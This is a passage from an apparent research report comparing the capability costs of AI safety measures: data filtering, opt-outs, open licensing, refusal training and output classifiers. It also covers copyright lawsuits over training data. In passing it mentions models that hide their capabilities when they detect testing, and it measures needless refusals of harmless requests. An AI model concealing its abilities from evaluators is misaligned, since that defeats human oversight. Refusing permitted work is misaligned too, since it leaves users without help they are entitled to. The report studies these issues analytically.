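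Moonshot then compared this version with one trained on the security data. Each model had to write working exploits for recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. It received the source code, the finished program and a short hint, and succeeded if it made the program run code of the attacker's choice. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives the score of the previous model, Kimi K3, for comparison.

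| Model | Tasks solved within three attempts |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, security data kept | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |

The filter doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%, but cancelled only about a sixth of the improvement over Kimi K3. Allowing three attempts makes the filter's effect look smaller. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, the success rate per attempt would be about 54% without the filter and 43% with it, though this is only a rough illustration because real tasks vary in difficulty. The released model, which anyone can download, can still write most of the exploits.

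The released model's later training included no deliberate security practice, yet the model solved far more of the tasks than Kimi K3. Most of the improvement therefore seems to have come from general practice at coding and long tasks. This fits Casper and colleagues' concern that unsafe abilities could emerge from data that has passed a filter.

K3.1 Pro is a weak test of what filtering could achieve, though, because Moonshot started filtering late. It built the model on the same base as Kimi K3 and did not remove security text from the original pretraining data, so the model had presumably been trained on a lot of text about software flaws before the filtering began. Rathi and Radford's medical filter was much less effective when they introduced it partway through training, and Moonshot introduced its filter even later. The Kimi results don't show whether filtering from the start would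 work much better or whether a model that programs well could still work out how to hack without having read about it.

Kimi K3's training data may have been filtered by accident. When British and American government testers asked the model to attack a simulated company network, it completed 17 of 32 steps on average, compared with 28.5 for the most capable US models, according to NIST, the US standards agency. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests this may be because Moonshot trained the model on the output of Anthropic's models, as a US official had alleged. Anthropic's models refuse advanced hacking requests, so their output would contain few examples of hacking. This explanation is speculative, and K3.1 Pro is some evidence against it, since that model became good at writing exploits after Moonshot had deliberately removed such examples from its training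 data.

### Whether Kimi's ordinary coding suffered

Kimi K3.1 Pro is still strong at coding. Moonshot reports a score of 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests coding agents on realistic tasks, compared with 66.4% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and 58.2% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. On Moonshot's own test of long coding projects, K3.1 Pro scored 61.2%, up from about 56% for Kimi K3.

These results rule out a disastrous loss, but not a moderate one. K3.1 Pro had much more reinforcement learning than Kimi K3, which could have hidden a loss of several points. Giving ordinary coding tests to both versions of K3.1 Pro would settle this, but the comparison Maier describes covers only exploits. Outside researchers can test the released model now that its parameters are public, but only Moonshot can test the other version.

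The modest reduction was enough for Moonshot's stated goal of not releasing a model that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability" (*Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model*, 2026). Moonshot says K3.1 Pro is weaker at hacking than proprietary models that had been public for at least three months. Under that standard, the acceptable level of hacking ability rises whenever a competitor releases a better model. A developer who wanted to keep the ability below a fixed level would have to remove much more, which would be more likely to weaken ordinary coding.

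### Image models

Developers have also tried training image generators on openly licensed material. CommonCanvas is a collection of about 70 million Creative Commons images. Many had no usable caption, so its creators used an existing model to write captions. In human ratings, their largest image generator came close to Stable Diffusion 2, which was trained on far more images from the web. But the captioning model had learned from web images, so CommonCanvas depends indirectly on unlicensed data, as synthetic text often does.

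Stable Diffusion 2.0 is the best-known case of users rejecting a filtered model. Stability AI released it in November 2022 after using a classifier to remove possibly sexual images from the training data. Users complained that it drew people badly and could no longer imitate particular artists. About two weeks later the company released version 2.1 with a looser filter and explained that the first filter had removed many ordinary pictures of people. The complaints about artists probably had a different cause, because the company had also replaced the part of the model that processes written prompts.

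The model therefore got worse at drawing people at least partly because the filter made mistakes. Friedrich and colleagues filtered out unsafe images without a general loss of quality, so a more precise filter might have prevented the complaints Stability AI received.

Adobe says it trained Firefly, its commercial image generator, on its own stock library, openly licensed images and works whose copyright had expired. In 2024 Bloomberg reported that about 5% of the training images were themselves AI-generated, some of them by Midjourney, a rival not restricted to licensed material. Firefly shows that a company with a large enough library can build a product trained largely on licensed images, though few other developers own a stock library. It is weak evidence of how much quality is lost by restricting the data, because Firefly and its rivals differ in design and budget as well as data.

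### How close each restriction has come to the frontier

Among language models trained under data restrictions, those closest to the frontier used hazard filtering. Kimi K3.1 Pro competes with leading proprietary models on coding, although Moonshot filtered the data only in the later stages of training. Apertus is the largest model in this section whose developers applied opt-outs retroactively, and it was already well behind the best open-weight models when it was released.

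Strict open licensing has been tested only at a much smaller scale. By the $6ND$ rule, the longer Comma run used about one seventy-fifth of the compute of Apertus 70B. Comma's near-parity with Llama 2 may not hold at larger scales, because a bigger model would have to repeat the text far more often. Training a 70-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens would take about 33 passes over the cleaned Common Pile. Chai and Xiong's predictor of harm from repetition, $R \cdot N/U$, would be nearly 100 times as large as it was for Comma, so Comma's results are a poor guide to how such a model would perform.

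## How these costs compare with other alignment taxes

Restricting the training data is one way to make a model safer or more acceptable. Developers also train models to refuse harmful requests, run separate programs that check the answers, and delay releases to do more testing. These methods have drawbacks too, and researchers have measured some of those drawbacks, so we can compare them with the losses from filters, opt-outs and licences.

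### Where the idea comes from

In a 2018 interview with 80,000 Hours, Paul Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI, described a tension between building the AI that works best and building AI that reliably tries to do what people want. He expected competition to push developers towards the more effective system. To prevent this, developers would have to agree to build the safer one, or researchers would have to make enough technical progress to remove the trade-off. He guessed that the problem might still be a third as large without competition, because most people want better technology soon.

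In a later talk, *Current work in AI alignment* (2020), Christiano discussed reducing the alignment tax by designing algorithms that are easier to align, or by aligning existing algorithms without making them perform worse. The EA Forum's *Alignment tax* also credits him with another approach, which is to get developers to accept the tax through persuasion or coordination.

LessWrong's *Alignment Tax* warns that the word "tax" wrongly suggests only money. In the best case it describes, the aligned system is as good as an unaligned one, so nobody has a reason to deploy the unaligned one. In the worst case, aligning the system makes it useless.

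An alignment tax can take the form of lower performance, extra spending or delay, and the form affects which developers can bear it. Customers notice lower performance and may switch to a rival, but they don't see extra spending, which a rich company can absorb more easily than a university can. A delay does the most commercial harm when competitors are moving fast.

In *Aligning an AGI adds significant development time* (2017), Eliezer Yudkowsky treated the tax as a delay. He argued that a careful project to build a very advanced AI would take at least 50% or two years longer, whichever is less, than one that cut every corner but had the same ideas and similar computing power. He relied largely on analogies with other engineering. For example, NASA has written almost error-free code for some projects at 100 times the usual cost per line. These analogies make a substantial delay plausible,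 but the 50% figure is his judgement.

### The first measurements

Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, measured the effect of a very mild safety measure. They tested Anthropic's models, which had between 13 million and 52 billion parameters, with and without a 4,600-word prompt containing 14 sample conversations with a polite, helpful and accurate assistant.

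On two tests of Python programming, the prompt made small models worse, apparently by confusing them, but improved the models with 13 billion and 52 billion parameters. On LAMBADA, the prompt slightly lowered scores at every model size. Changing the test's formatting had a much bigger effect. Askell and colleagues warned that stronger measures might reduce capability more.

In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI had contractors write good answers and rank model-written answers. They trained a second model to predict the rankings, then trained GPT-3 to write answers that the second model would score highly. The resulting model, InstructGPT, did worse than GPT-3 on HellaSwag, two reading comprehension tests and French-to-English translation.

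The team recovered most of the loss by mixing some ordinary pretraining text into the training. The corrected model beat GPT-3 on HellaSwag but remained behind in reading comprehension and translation. Penalising the model for moving too far from its original behaviour was a simpler fix, but it never fully restored the reading scores.

Training the supervised model and the final reinforcement learning model took less than 2% as much compute as pretraining GPT-3. The supervised model took 4.9 petaflop/s-days (a unit of computation) and the reinforcement learning model took 60, compared with 3,640 for pretraining. This comparison leaves out the contractors' wages.

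Evaluators preferred InstructGPT's answers to those of the same-sized GPT-3 about 85% of the time, and they even preferred a version with 1.3 billion parameters to GPT-3 with 175 billion. So OpenAI had a commercial reason to use the method despite the lower benchmark scores. Restricting the training data has no comparable benefit for users, since honouring a publisher's opt-out does not make the answers more helpful.

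Ouyang and colleagues saw the low tax as important because "any technique with a high tax might not see adoption".

### Reasoning lost to safety training

Later research has focused on reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) states that fine-tuning on safety data "will inevitably sacrifice" general performance. It traces the trade-off to image classifiers, which lost accuracy when researchers trained them to resist deliberately misleading pictures.

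Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Tax*, found one of the largest losses. They started with s1.1-32B, a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model that often answered harmful questions, and trained it for five passes over 1,000 examples of refusals. One version learned from "direct" refusals, which all contained the same short piece of reasoning, and another from refusals with long reasoning, taken from the SafeChain dataset.

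| Model | AIME 2024 | GPQA | MATH500 | Average | Harmful questions answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 16.7 | 40.4 | 65.2 | 40.8 | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training | 40.0 | 58.6 | 91.6 | 63.4 | 60.4% |
| Then direct refusals | 13.3 | 35.4 | 48.8 | 32.5 | 0.8% |
| Then SafeChain refusals | 30.0 | 51.5 | 87.4 | 56.3 | 30.8% |

AIME and MATH500 contain maths problems, and GPQA contains science questions that require PhD-level knowledge. The direct refusals almost eliminated harmful answers but lowered scores by more than reasoning training had raised them. SafeChain did much less damage, partly because it changed the model less, but the model still answered nearly a third of the harmful questions.

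The results varied between models. Training on SafeChain lowered the GPQA score of a DeepSeek model of the same size by only 1 point. Huang and colleagues suspect this is because the SafeChain examples came from a closely related DeepSeek model, so they resembled the way the model already reasoned. Another model, LIMO, lost 8 points and became no safer.

These figures probably overstate how much capability a competent developer would lose. The team trained on refusals alone, with no reasoning problems, although Ouyang and colleagues had already shown that mixing in ordinary text helps. The direct refusals all contained the same short reasoning, which may also have taught the model to stop reasoning too early. Some of the scores are also imprecise. AIME has only 30 questions, so SafeChain's 10-point drop on it amounts to three more wrong answers.

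Models lose less capability when safety training is done more carefully. *ThinkSafe* (2026) has the model generate its own safety examples, which keeps them close to its normal style. This made a model with 0.6 billion parameters safer than a standard reinforcement learning method did, with similar reasoning ability. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes other approaches, such as freezing the parameters that matter most for reasoning.

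Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, report removing the tax altogether. They define it as

$$T = \max\bigl(0,\; J(\theta_0) - J(\theta)\bigr)$$

where $J$ is the average score on reasoning tasks, $\theta_0$ is the model before safety training and $\theta$ is the model afterwards. Their method trains on safety and reasoning problems together. At each step, it calculates the change in parameters that would most improve safety, $g_s$, and the change that would most improve reasoning, $g_r$. If the two conflict, it removes the part of the safety change that would harm reasoning:

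$$\tilde{g}_s = g_s - \frac{\min(0,\, \langle g_s, g_r \rangle)}{\lVert g_r \rVert^2}\, g_r$$

The term $\langle g_s, g_r \rangle$ is negative when the changes point in opposing directions. Otherwise, the subtracted term is zero and the safety change is unchanged. The team also selects reasoning problems that conflict least with the safety training, so that the correction removes less of the safety change.

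Sun and colleagues tested a training method on models with 1.5 billion to 671 billion parameters and found that it improved safety and reduced needless refusals without a loss of general reasoning. This is good evidence against the survey's claim that a loss is inevitable. But the method directly protects only the kinds of reasoning in its training mix, mainly maths, programming and questions with checkable answers. It also needs another language model to grade the answers, so avoiding the loss takes extra compute.

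This definition of the tax could also hide a loss. The method includes practice at reasoning, so the finished model could match its original score, which would count as no tax, and still be weaker than a model given only that practice.

### Needless refusals and running costs

A model can keep all its knowledge and still become less useful if it refuses harmless requests. For a vaccine researcher, a model that won't discuss a virus is about as unhelpful as one that has never read about it. Maths and science tests don't measure this loss.

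Anthropic tested classifiers that check what users ask and what the model writes. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) reported that they raised the refusal rate on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points and the compute needed to answer requests by 23.7%. A follow-up, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), described a system that runs lightweight checks on all traffic and more compute-intensive ones only on suspicious exchanges. This system used a fortieth of the compute of the team's baseline classifier and refused 0.05% of real traffic.

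A classifier uses compute every time someone uses the model, while a data filter uses it only once per training run. If a company used as much compute to answer requests as to train the model, the 2025 classifiers would add compute equal to about 24% of the training run. O'Brien and colleagues' biology filter added less than 1%. The difference would be far smaller with the 2026 classifier design, which uses less compute.

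Classifiers are more flexible than data filtering, because a company can update them or switch them off for approved users without retraining the model. But they offer little protection once anyone can download the model and run it without them. The Singapore Consensus, a statement of research priorities (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), describes selecting and filtering training data as currently the hardest safeguard to remove from a released model.

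Filtering can itself cause needless refusals, as it did in Rathi and Radford's document-filtered model.

### The costs side by side

The table covers data restrictions and the safety measures that developers apply after pretraining. A cell is empty if the quantity does not apply or the studies did not measure it.

| Measure | Data removed | General loss | Loss in the target or worst-affected subject | Compute | Who bears the loss |
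|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues' weapons-biology filter | 8–9% of documents | 0.1–1.7 points on MMLU | 8–9 points on hazard questions | Under 1% of training | Virologists |
| Maiwald and colleagues' viral protein filter | | At most 0.008 nats | 0.124 in the score for ranking viral mutations | | Virologists |
| Longpre and colleagues' moderate toxicity filter | 14% of text | 1.2% in question answering | 1.6% in recognising toxicity | | Forum moderators |
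| Fan and colleagues' opt-out filter | 8% of tokens | None detected | 1.6 points on biomedical questions | | Medical users |
| Open licences only, in Kandpal and colleagues' and Nguyen and colleagues' tests | | 3–9 points | 8 points on HellaSwag | | Most users, especially on everyday subjects |
| Roland and colleagues' removable modules | | 6% of effective compute | 39% of effective compute | | All users, slightly |
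| Ouyang and colleagues' human feedback training | | Small losses in reading and translation | | Under 2% of pretraining | Users who need those skills |
| Huang and colleagues' direct refusals | | 31 points in reasoning | 43 points on MATH500 | 10 minutes on 8 chips | Users who need reasoning |
| Huang and colleagues' SafeChain refusals | | 7 points in reasoning | 10 points on AIME | 15 minutes on 8 chips | Users who need reasoning |
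| Sharma and colleagues' classifiers | | 0.38 points more refusals | | 23.7% more per answer | The developer, and users whose harmless requests it refuses |

The rows use different tests and models, so small differences between them mean little. Even so, hazard filters and opt-outs are clearly among the measures with smaller capability losses. Strict open licensing reduces capability more, and the loss in general capability is of the same order as that from SafeChain.

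The compute a method uses is a poor guide to the size of its alignment tax. Training on Huang and colleagues' direct refusals took only ten minutes but caused the largest capability loss in the table.

The measures also differ in how many users they affect. A biology filter makes a model much less useful to a small number of specialists, who may have few alternatives if every leading developer uses the same filter. Refusal training that weakens reasoning affects far more customers, so developers have a stronger commercial reason to fix it.

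### Turning a compute penalty into months

AI developers keep finding ways to reach the same performance with less compute, so a penalty measured in compute can also be expressed as a delay. If the compute needed for a given result halves every $H$ months, a restriction that wastes a fraction $p$ of the compute sets a developer back by

$$H \log_2\!\left(\frac{1}{1-p}\right) \text{ months}$$

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, estimated a halving time of about eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14. Roland and colleagues' modules had a penalty of 6% on ordinary text, which works out as follows:

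$$8 \times \log_2\!\left(\frac{1}{0.94}\right) \approx 0.7 \text{ months}$$

This is about three weeks, with a confidence interval of two to five and a half weeks. When up to 20 topics were removable, the penalty was about 12%, which corresponds to a month and a half.

Epoch AI, a research institute, finds that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed models by four months on average. If the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halves every eight months, a restriction would cause the same delay by wasting about 29% of a developer's compute. Across the confidence interval for the halving time, the figure ranges from 18% to 43%.

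These ranges understate the uncertainty. The 6% penalty comes from a small model trained on children's stories, and the halving time comes from language models released between 2012 and 2023. If algorithms now improve faster, the delay is shorter. The halving time also covers only pretraining, but according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), improvements increasingly come from later stages.

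A developer that can afford about 6% more compute can avoid the delay. The calculation works less well when a restriction makes text scarce, because more compute cannot fully replace missing text. It doesn't work at all when a restriction removes a whole subject, because a model trained without any virology won't catch up in virology after a few weeks of general progress.

### Whether cheap filters mean cheap alignment

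Perhaps AI can be made safe in general with little loss of capability, since filtering hazardous data causes so little. O'Brien and colleagues, Chen and colleagues, and Maiwald and colleagues all removed hazardous subjects with little or no loss of general capability. Ouyang and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), calling their results "good news for RLHF as a low-tax alignment technique". Sun and colleagues' work suggests that researchers can eliminate even a large alignment tax if they try.

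The optimistic case only requires a set of safety measures that together set a developer back by less than the normal gap between competitors. A delay of a few weeks would meet that condition. Companies could then be safe without losing their customers, and Christiano's worry about competition would matter less.

Some of the evidence on data restrictions has no bearing on alignment. Training only on openly licensed text doesn't in itself make a model safer, since an open licence can cover a virology paper and a copyrighted novel can be harmless. Neither the 3 to 9 points lost through strict licensing nor the small loss from opt-outs should therefore count as evidence of how much capability is lost to alignment.

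Hazard filters improve safety mostly by removing knowledge. Christiano defines alignment in terms of what a system is trying to do, so a model that knows nothing about viruses could still be misaligned and deceive its users. Filtering also doesn't provide the tests that the Singapore Consensus calls for, which must work even when a model can tell it is being tested and may hide what it can do.

A model's knowledge and aims aren't completely separate. When Tice and colleagues removed most text about AI from their model's training data, its rate of bad choices fell from 45% to 31%, and its average capability fell by only 1 point. This is probably the best evidence that data filtering can change how a model behaves with little loss of capability, but the filtered model still made many bad choices.

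Yudkowsky argues that alignment is like a software feature that affects every part of a program and has to work reliably the first time, rather than a separate part that developers can add or remove. On this view, a biology filter reduces capability only slightly because it addresses an unusually easy problem. It is easier than filtering cybersecurity data, for example, because most customers never need the dangerous parts of biology.

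Model size is another reason for caution. Askell and colleagues found that their prompt harmed small models and helped large ones, so a small experiment would have overestimated the tax. Small experiments may instead underestimate the tax from data restrictions, because larger models probably lose more when text is scarce and may need broader filters that reduce capability further.

The evidence therefore supports a narrow version of the optimistic view, in which developers can remove bounded subjects that few customers need with little loss of capability. It is much weaker evidence about measures that limit what customers are paying for. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Christiano imagined an AI that proposes a design for a particle accelerator and defends it with an argument that no human can follow. The owners can approve the design without understanding it, or reject it and give up whatever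 the AI could have achieved with it. Owners who insisted on understanding would give up more capability as AI systems improved, and experiments with data filters don't measure that loss.

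## Which restrictions developers have accepted

A developer's choice to adopt a restriction, refuse it or pay to avoid it gives some idea of how much capability the restriction takes away. But a choice is harder to interpret than an experiment, because companies also weigh the price, the chance of a lawsuit and what their rivals are doing. A company that pays for a newspaper's archive may want a better model, the right to show users today's news, or to avoid being sued by the publisher. Companies' statements are also selective. Internal messages that come out in court are more candid, but only a few companies have had to hand them over, and opposing lawyers quote the most damaging lines.

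### Filtering for hazards and abuse

Leading developers have filtered sexual and hazardous content mostly voluntarily. In its 2023 technical report on GPT-4, OpenAI said it had reduced the amount of erotic text in the pretraining data. For GPT-4o, a year later, it also filtered out material on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and it reused those filters for its open-weight gpt-oss models. Google lists "safety filtering" as a data-processing step in its 2025 model card for Gemini 3 Pro. Anthropic published Chen and colleagues' filtering experiment, but doing so did not commit it to filtering the data for every released model. Maiwald and colleagues write that filtering has been "the safeguard of choice" among developers of biology models.

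These statements seldom come with numbers, as Casper and colleagues complain. Developers can clearly measure their filters when they want to. The *Beam Model Technical Report*, from the company Reflection, follows its web text (excluding pages in languages other than English) through each stage of quality filtering:

| Stage | Tokens left |
|---|---|
| After removing exact copies | 111.0 trillion |
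| After removing near-copies | 52.7 trillion |
| After simple rules | 19.5 trillion |
| After quality classifiers | 9.7 trillion |

Reflection therefore discarded 91% of these tokens by choice, more than ten times the share that the opt-out and weapons-biology filters remove. It then trained on the remaining English web pages for about one and a half passes. Developers evidently accept losing a lot of text they consider poor, but take more care with text they value. When Reflection found that standard quality rules would delete 80–88% of the technical web text it wanted to keep, it wrote separate rules for mathematics, code and science.

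Comparable figures for hazard filters on commercial models are hard to find. Since August 2025 the European Union has required developers of new general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data, but under the official template they need only describe in general terms how they removed illegal content. Outsiders therefore can't tell a strict filter from one that removes very little.

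Filtering also carries a financial risk that is not included in the compute cost. Casper and colleagues point out that a developer may not discover that a filter failed until the end of a long training run, and may then have to retrain the model.

Meta chose not to filter toxic text from Llama 2's training data in 2023, though it removed sites with a lot of personal information. Its researchers wanted the model to remain useful for tasks such as detecting hate speech. They also worried that heavy filtering would erase some demographic groups from the data, and expected a model that had seen toxic text to need fewer examples in safety training. The experiments on toxicity filters give some support to each of these reasons, so a developer may refuse a safety filter partly for the sake of safety. A year later, Meta removed known adult sites from the data for Llama 3.

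### What companies promise about opt-outs

The largest AI companies say their training crawlers obey robots.txt. OpenAI told website owners how to block GPTBot when it announced the crawler in 2023, and Anthropic's system cards describe a similar policy. Google lets owners opt their content out of training for its Gemini models through a robots.txt entry called Google-Extended.

Measurements, including the two 2025 studies cited by Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, mostly support these promises. A company may interpret the rule very literally, however. In July 2024, Anthropic's crawler visited the repair site iFixit about a million times in a day, although iFixit's terms of use forbade AI training. The visits stopped after iFixit added the crawler to its robots.txt file.

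Other data suggest worse compliance. TollBit, which helps websites charge AI companies, reported that the share of AI bots' page requests that ignored robots.txt rose from 3.3% in late 2024 to about 13% in the second quarter of 2025. In August 2025 the internet company Cloudflare set up new websites that barred all bots, then got detailed answers about them from the chatbot of Perplexity, a search company. Cloudflare accused Perplexity of disguising its crawler. Perplexity replied that Cloudflare had misidentified the traffic and confused crawling with fetching a page for a user. TollBit and Cloudflare both sell tools for controlling bots, so they benefit if website owners are worried.

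The two sets of findings may not conflict, because a company can honour opt-outs when it collects training data and ignore them in a search product. Much of the disputed traffic comes from programs that fetch a page to answer a question, and Perplexity states in its documentation that its program for doing this generally ignores robots.txt.

Google's policy is similar. In an antitrust trial in May 2025, Eli Collins, a vice-president at Google DeepMind, confirmed that Google's search division could train its AI on pages whose owners had opted out of AI training. Owners who wanted to prevent that had to leave Google's search results as well. Bloomberg reported that, according to a document shown at the trial, removing opted-out material cut one collection from 160 billion tokens to 80 billion. That is half the collection, far more than the 8% that Fan and colleagues removed. The collection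 may have been unusually rich in publishers' text, but the figure suggests that honouring opt-outs can remove much more of a company's text than the open experiments imply.

These policies govern what crawlers collect, but they don't commit a company to delete pages it copied before the owner objected. Apertus's developers did delete such pages.

### The EU code of practice

In the European Union, an opt-out has legal force. A 2019 copyright directive allows companies to copy lawfully accessible works for text and data mining (automated analysis of large collections), unless the owner has opted out. The AI Act of 2024 requires developers of general-purpose models to have a policy for identifying and respecting these opt-outs. Its preamble extends this duty to any developer that offers a model in the EU, wherever the model was trained.

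Developers can show that they comply by signing a code of practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025. Companies that sign its copyright chapter agree to obey robots.txt, not to bypass paywalls, and to keep their crawlers away from sites that courts or public authorities have identified as persistently infringing copyright. They also agree to reduce the risk of infringing output and to accept complaints from rights holders.

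OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French company Mistral signed the code, though Google complained that parts of it departed from EU copyright law. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and called the copyright provisions overreach. Meta refused to sign, and Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the AI Act. The first list of signatories, in August 2025, included no major Chinese developer.

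The signatures are only weak evidence that respecting opt-outs has little effect on capability, because most of the signatories had already promised to obey robots.txt. Meta and xAI, which refused to sign, are still legally required to respect opt-outs in some way, but they avoid endorsing the Commission's interpretation of what that involves.

### What court records show about books

Books better show what developers will do to get text they value. OpenAI told a UK House of Lords committee, in evidence published in January 2024, that it would be "impossible to train today's leading AI models without using copyrighted materials". It added that a model trained only on public-domain works from more than a century ago might be an interesting experiment but would not meet people's needs.

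The quoted claim is nearly true by definition. Copyright covers almost everything people write today, including most openly licensed text, so even Comma's developers used copyrighted material. The claim leaves open whether a company could train a leading model using only text it has permission to use. OpenAI also had an interest in the answer, since the committee was considering what copyright law should allow. By then the company had signed licences with the Associated Press and the German publisher Axel Springer.

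Documents from *Kadrey v. Meta*, a lawsuit that authors filed in California, show that Meta seriously considered licensing books. Its staff contacted publishers and discussed spending up to $100 million, but learned that publishers often did not hold the right to license books for AI training because authors had kept it. Meta then turned to LibGen, a pirate library.

In an internal email, a Meta product manager called LibGen "essential to meet SOTA [state-of-the-art] numbers across all categories" and added that OpenAI and Mistral were reportedly using it too. According to the email, the team had received approval after an escalation to "MZ", apparently Mark Zuckerberg. Another employee warned that licensing even one book would weaken Meta's argument that training is fair use, the US doctrine that permits some copying without permission.

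Meta argued in court that no single book mattered. Its expert estimated that one book changed a model's performance on standard benchmarks by less than 0.06%, which Meta described as no different from noise. This is compatible with the manager's email, because other books can make up for the loss of one but not for the loss of a whole library. The estimate is relevant to what one author could charge, but it doesn't show how much a model would lose without any books. The email doesn't measure that loss either, and a manager asking for approval has a reason to exaggerate.

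Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta on fair use in June 2025 because the writers suing the company had offered too little evidence that its models harmed the market for their books. He stressed that the ruling did not make Meta's use of books lawful in general. He also rejected the idea that a loss in court would stop the technology, reasoning that companies would find a way to pay for books if the books were as valuable as the companies said.

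### Why Anthropic started buying books

Two days earlier, in *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup had described how Anthropic downloaded more than seven million pirated copies of books. It could have bought or licensed them, but preferred to avoid what its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called a "legal/practice/business slog". Anthropic later became "not so gung ho about" training on pirated books "for legal reasons". It spent many millions of dollars on printed books, cut off the bindings and scanned the pages.

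Alsup accepted both this and the training itself as fair use, but left Anthropic facing a trial over its library of pirated copies. US law allows damages of up to $150,000 for each work that a company wilfully infringes. The settlement covered about 482,000 works, so damages could in theory have reached around $72 billion. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or roughly $3,100 a book. *AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist* (Mills, 2026) reports that the court gave final approval in July 2026 and that Anthropic has to destroy the pirated files. The payment settled claims about past copying but did not license future training.

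### What licences cost

Companies rarely publish the terms of their licensing deals, but the press has reported some of the prices:

| Supplier and buyer | Year | Reported price |
|---|---|---|
| Reddit and Google | 2024 | About $60 million a year |
| News Corp and OpenAI | 2024 | More than $250 million over five years |
| HarperCollins and Microsoft | 2024 | $5,000 a book for three years, shared equally by author and publisher |
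| *New York Times* and Amazon | 2025 | $20–25 million a year |

These prices do not directly measure what the text adds to a model. Fan and colleagues found that removing news sites had no detectable effect on general benchmarks, yet news publishers have signed some of the largest deals. These deals often cover more than training. For example, OpenAI is allowed to display News Corp's articles in its answers, and users want current news whether or not old articles improve the model. A licence also removes the risk that the publisher will sue over the same text.

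Three-year licences for the 482,000 books in the Anthropic settlement would have cost about $2.4 billion at the HarperCollins price. Anthropic paid less than that to settle, though it got no future rights and also had to pay its lawyers. HarperCollins' price probably wouldn't hold for half a million books, many of them obscure, but the comparison shows why a settlement of this size might not deter a rich company.

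Paying everyone would cost far more. If a typical book has 100,000 tokens, $5,000 a book is 5 cents a token, and a trillion tokens would cost $50 billion. Owners of ordinary web pages would presumably accept far less. *The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data* (Kandpal and Raffel, 2025) estimates that hiring people to write the training data of 64 language models from scratch would cost 10 to 1,000 times as much as training the models, even at low wages.

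That is an estimate of the labour in the text, not of what its owners would charge for a copy. A blogger who wrote a recipe for fun might license it for a few cents, but finding the blogger and agreeing terms could easily cost more than the licence. The same may be true of other small websites.

### What the Third Circuit decided

In September 2026, the US Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit upheld Thomson Reuters' win in *Thomson Reuters v. Ross*, the first copyright dispute over AI training to reach a US appeals court, according to Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Upholds Thomson Reuters' Landmark Win in AI Training Lawsuit* (2026). The ruling may raise the legal risk of training without a licence.

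Ross Intelligence sold a search engine that answered lawyers' questions with passages from about ten million judicial opinions, which are free of copyright. Ross wanted to train it on Westlaw, Thomson Reuters' legal research service. Thomson Reuters refused to grant a licence (Skadden, *Court Reverses Itself in AI Training Data Case*, 2025), so Ross bought training material from another company.

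That company wrote about 25,000 memos, each with a legal question and four to six passages graded by how well they answered it. Its writers based many of the questions on Westlaw's headnotes, which are editors' short summaries of the points of law in an opinion. A lower court compared 2,830 headnotes with the matching questions and found the wording of 2,243 so close that no reasonable juror could doubt the writers had copied them.

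Montgomery-Reeves, writing for the appeals court in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc* (2026), upheld the lower court's rulings that Westlaw's headnotes are original enough for copyright to protect them and that Ross's use of them was not fair use. Ross had set out to compete directly with Westlaw, and some law firms switched to Ross.

The court called Ross's use "minimally transformative at best", according to TechSpot's *A court just ruled that training an AI on someone else's editorial* (2026). Users never saw the headnotes, but that did not matter because training was only a step towards building a competing service. Mills quotes the court's finding that a market for headnotes as training data was "rapidly developing". Thomson Reuters was already using the headnotes to train its own AI tools.

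The decision does not settle whether companies may train chatbots on copyrighted text. Ross's engine could only retrieve existing passages, and Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that the court stressed this was not a generative AI case. The ruling binds federal courts in Pennsylvania, New Jersey, Delaware and the US Virgin Islands, but not in California, where the Meta and Anthropic cases arose. It also covers only part of a case that is still open. Mills's headline implies that any licensing market is enough to defeat fair use, which goes well beyond the ruling, because competition with Westlaw was central to the decision.

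The Third Circuit's treatment of the licensing market could still matter elsewhere. Chhabria and Alsup both refused to count lost fees for AI training as harm to authors. Chhabria thought the argument was circular, since authors lose a fee only if the law already entitles them to one. The Third Circuit did count harm to a market for training data. If other courts follow it, each new licensing deal could strengthen later lawsuits by making it harder for the company that paid, or its rivals, to claim fair use.

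Commentators disagree about the ruling, much as their affiliations would suggest. Madigan (2026) wrote *Fair Use Analysis in 'Thomson Reuters' Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* for the Copyright Alliance, which represents copyright owners. *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026), from Authors Alliance, a group of authors who favour wide access to their work, argues that the court misapplied the merger doctrine. Under that doctrine, copyright does not protect wording when there are very few ways to express an idea. A short, accurate statement of a legal rule is a plausible example of such wording.

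### Whether the law should require licences

Developers argue that training turns works into something new and that asking permission for every page would be impractical. One developer, Ross, told the appeals court that fair use in AI training was "paramount" to national security, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ross Invokes Anthropic National Security Clash in Fair Use Case* (2026).

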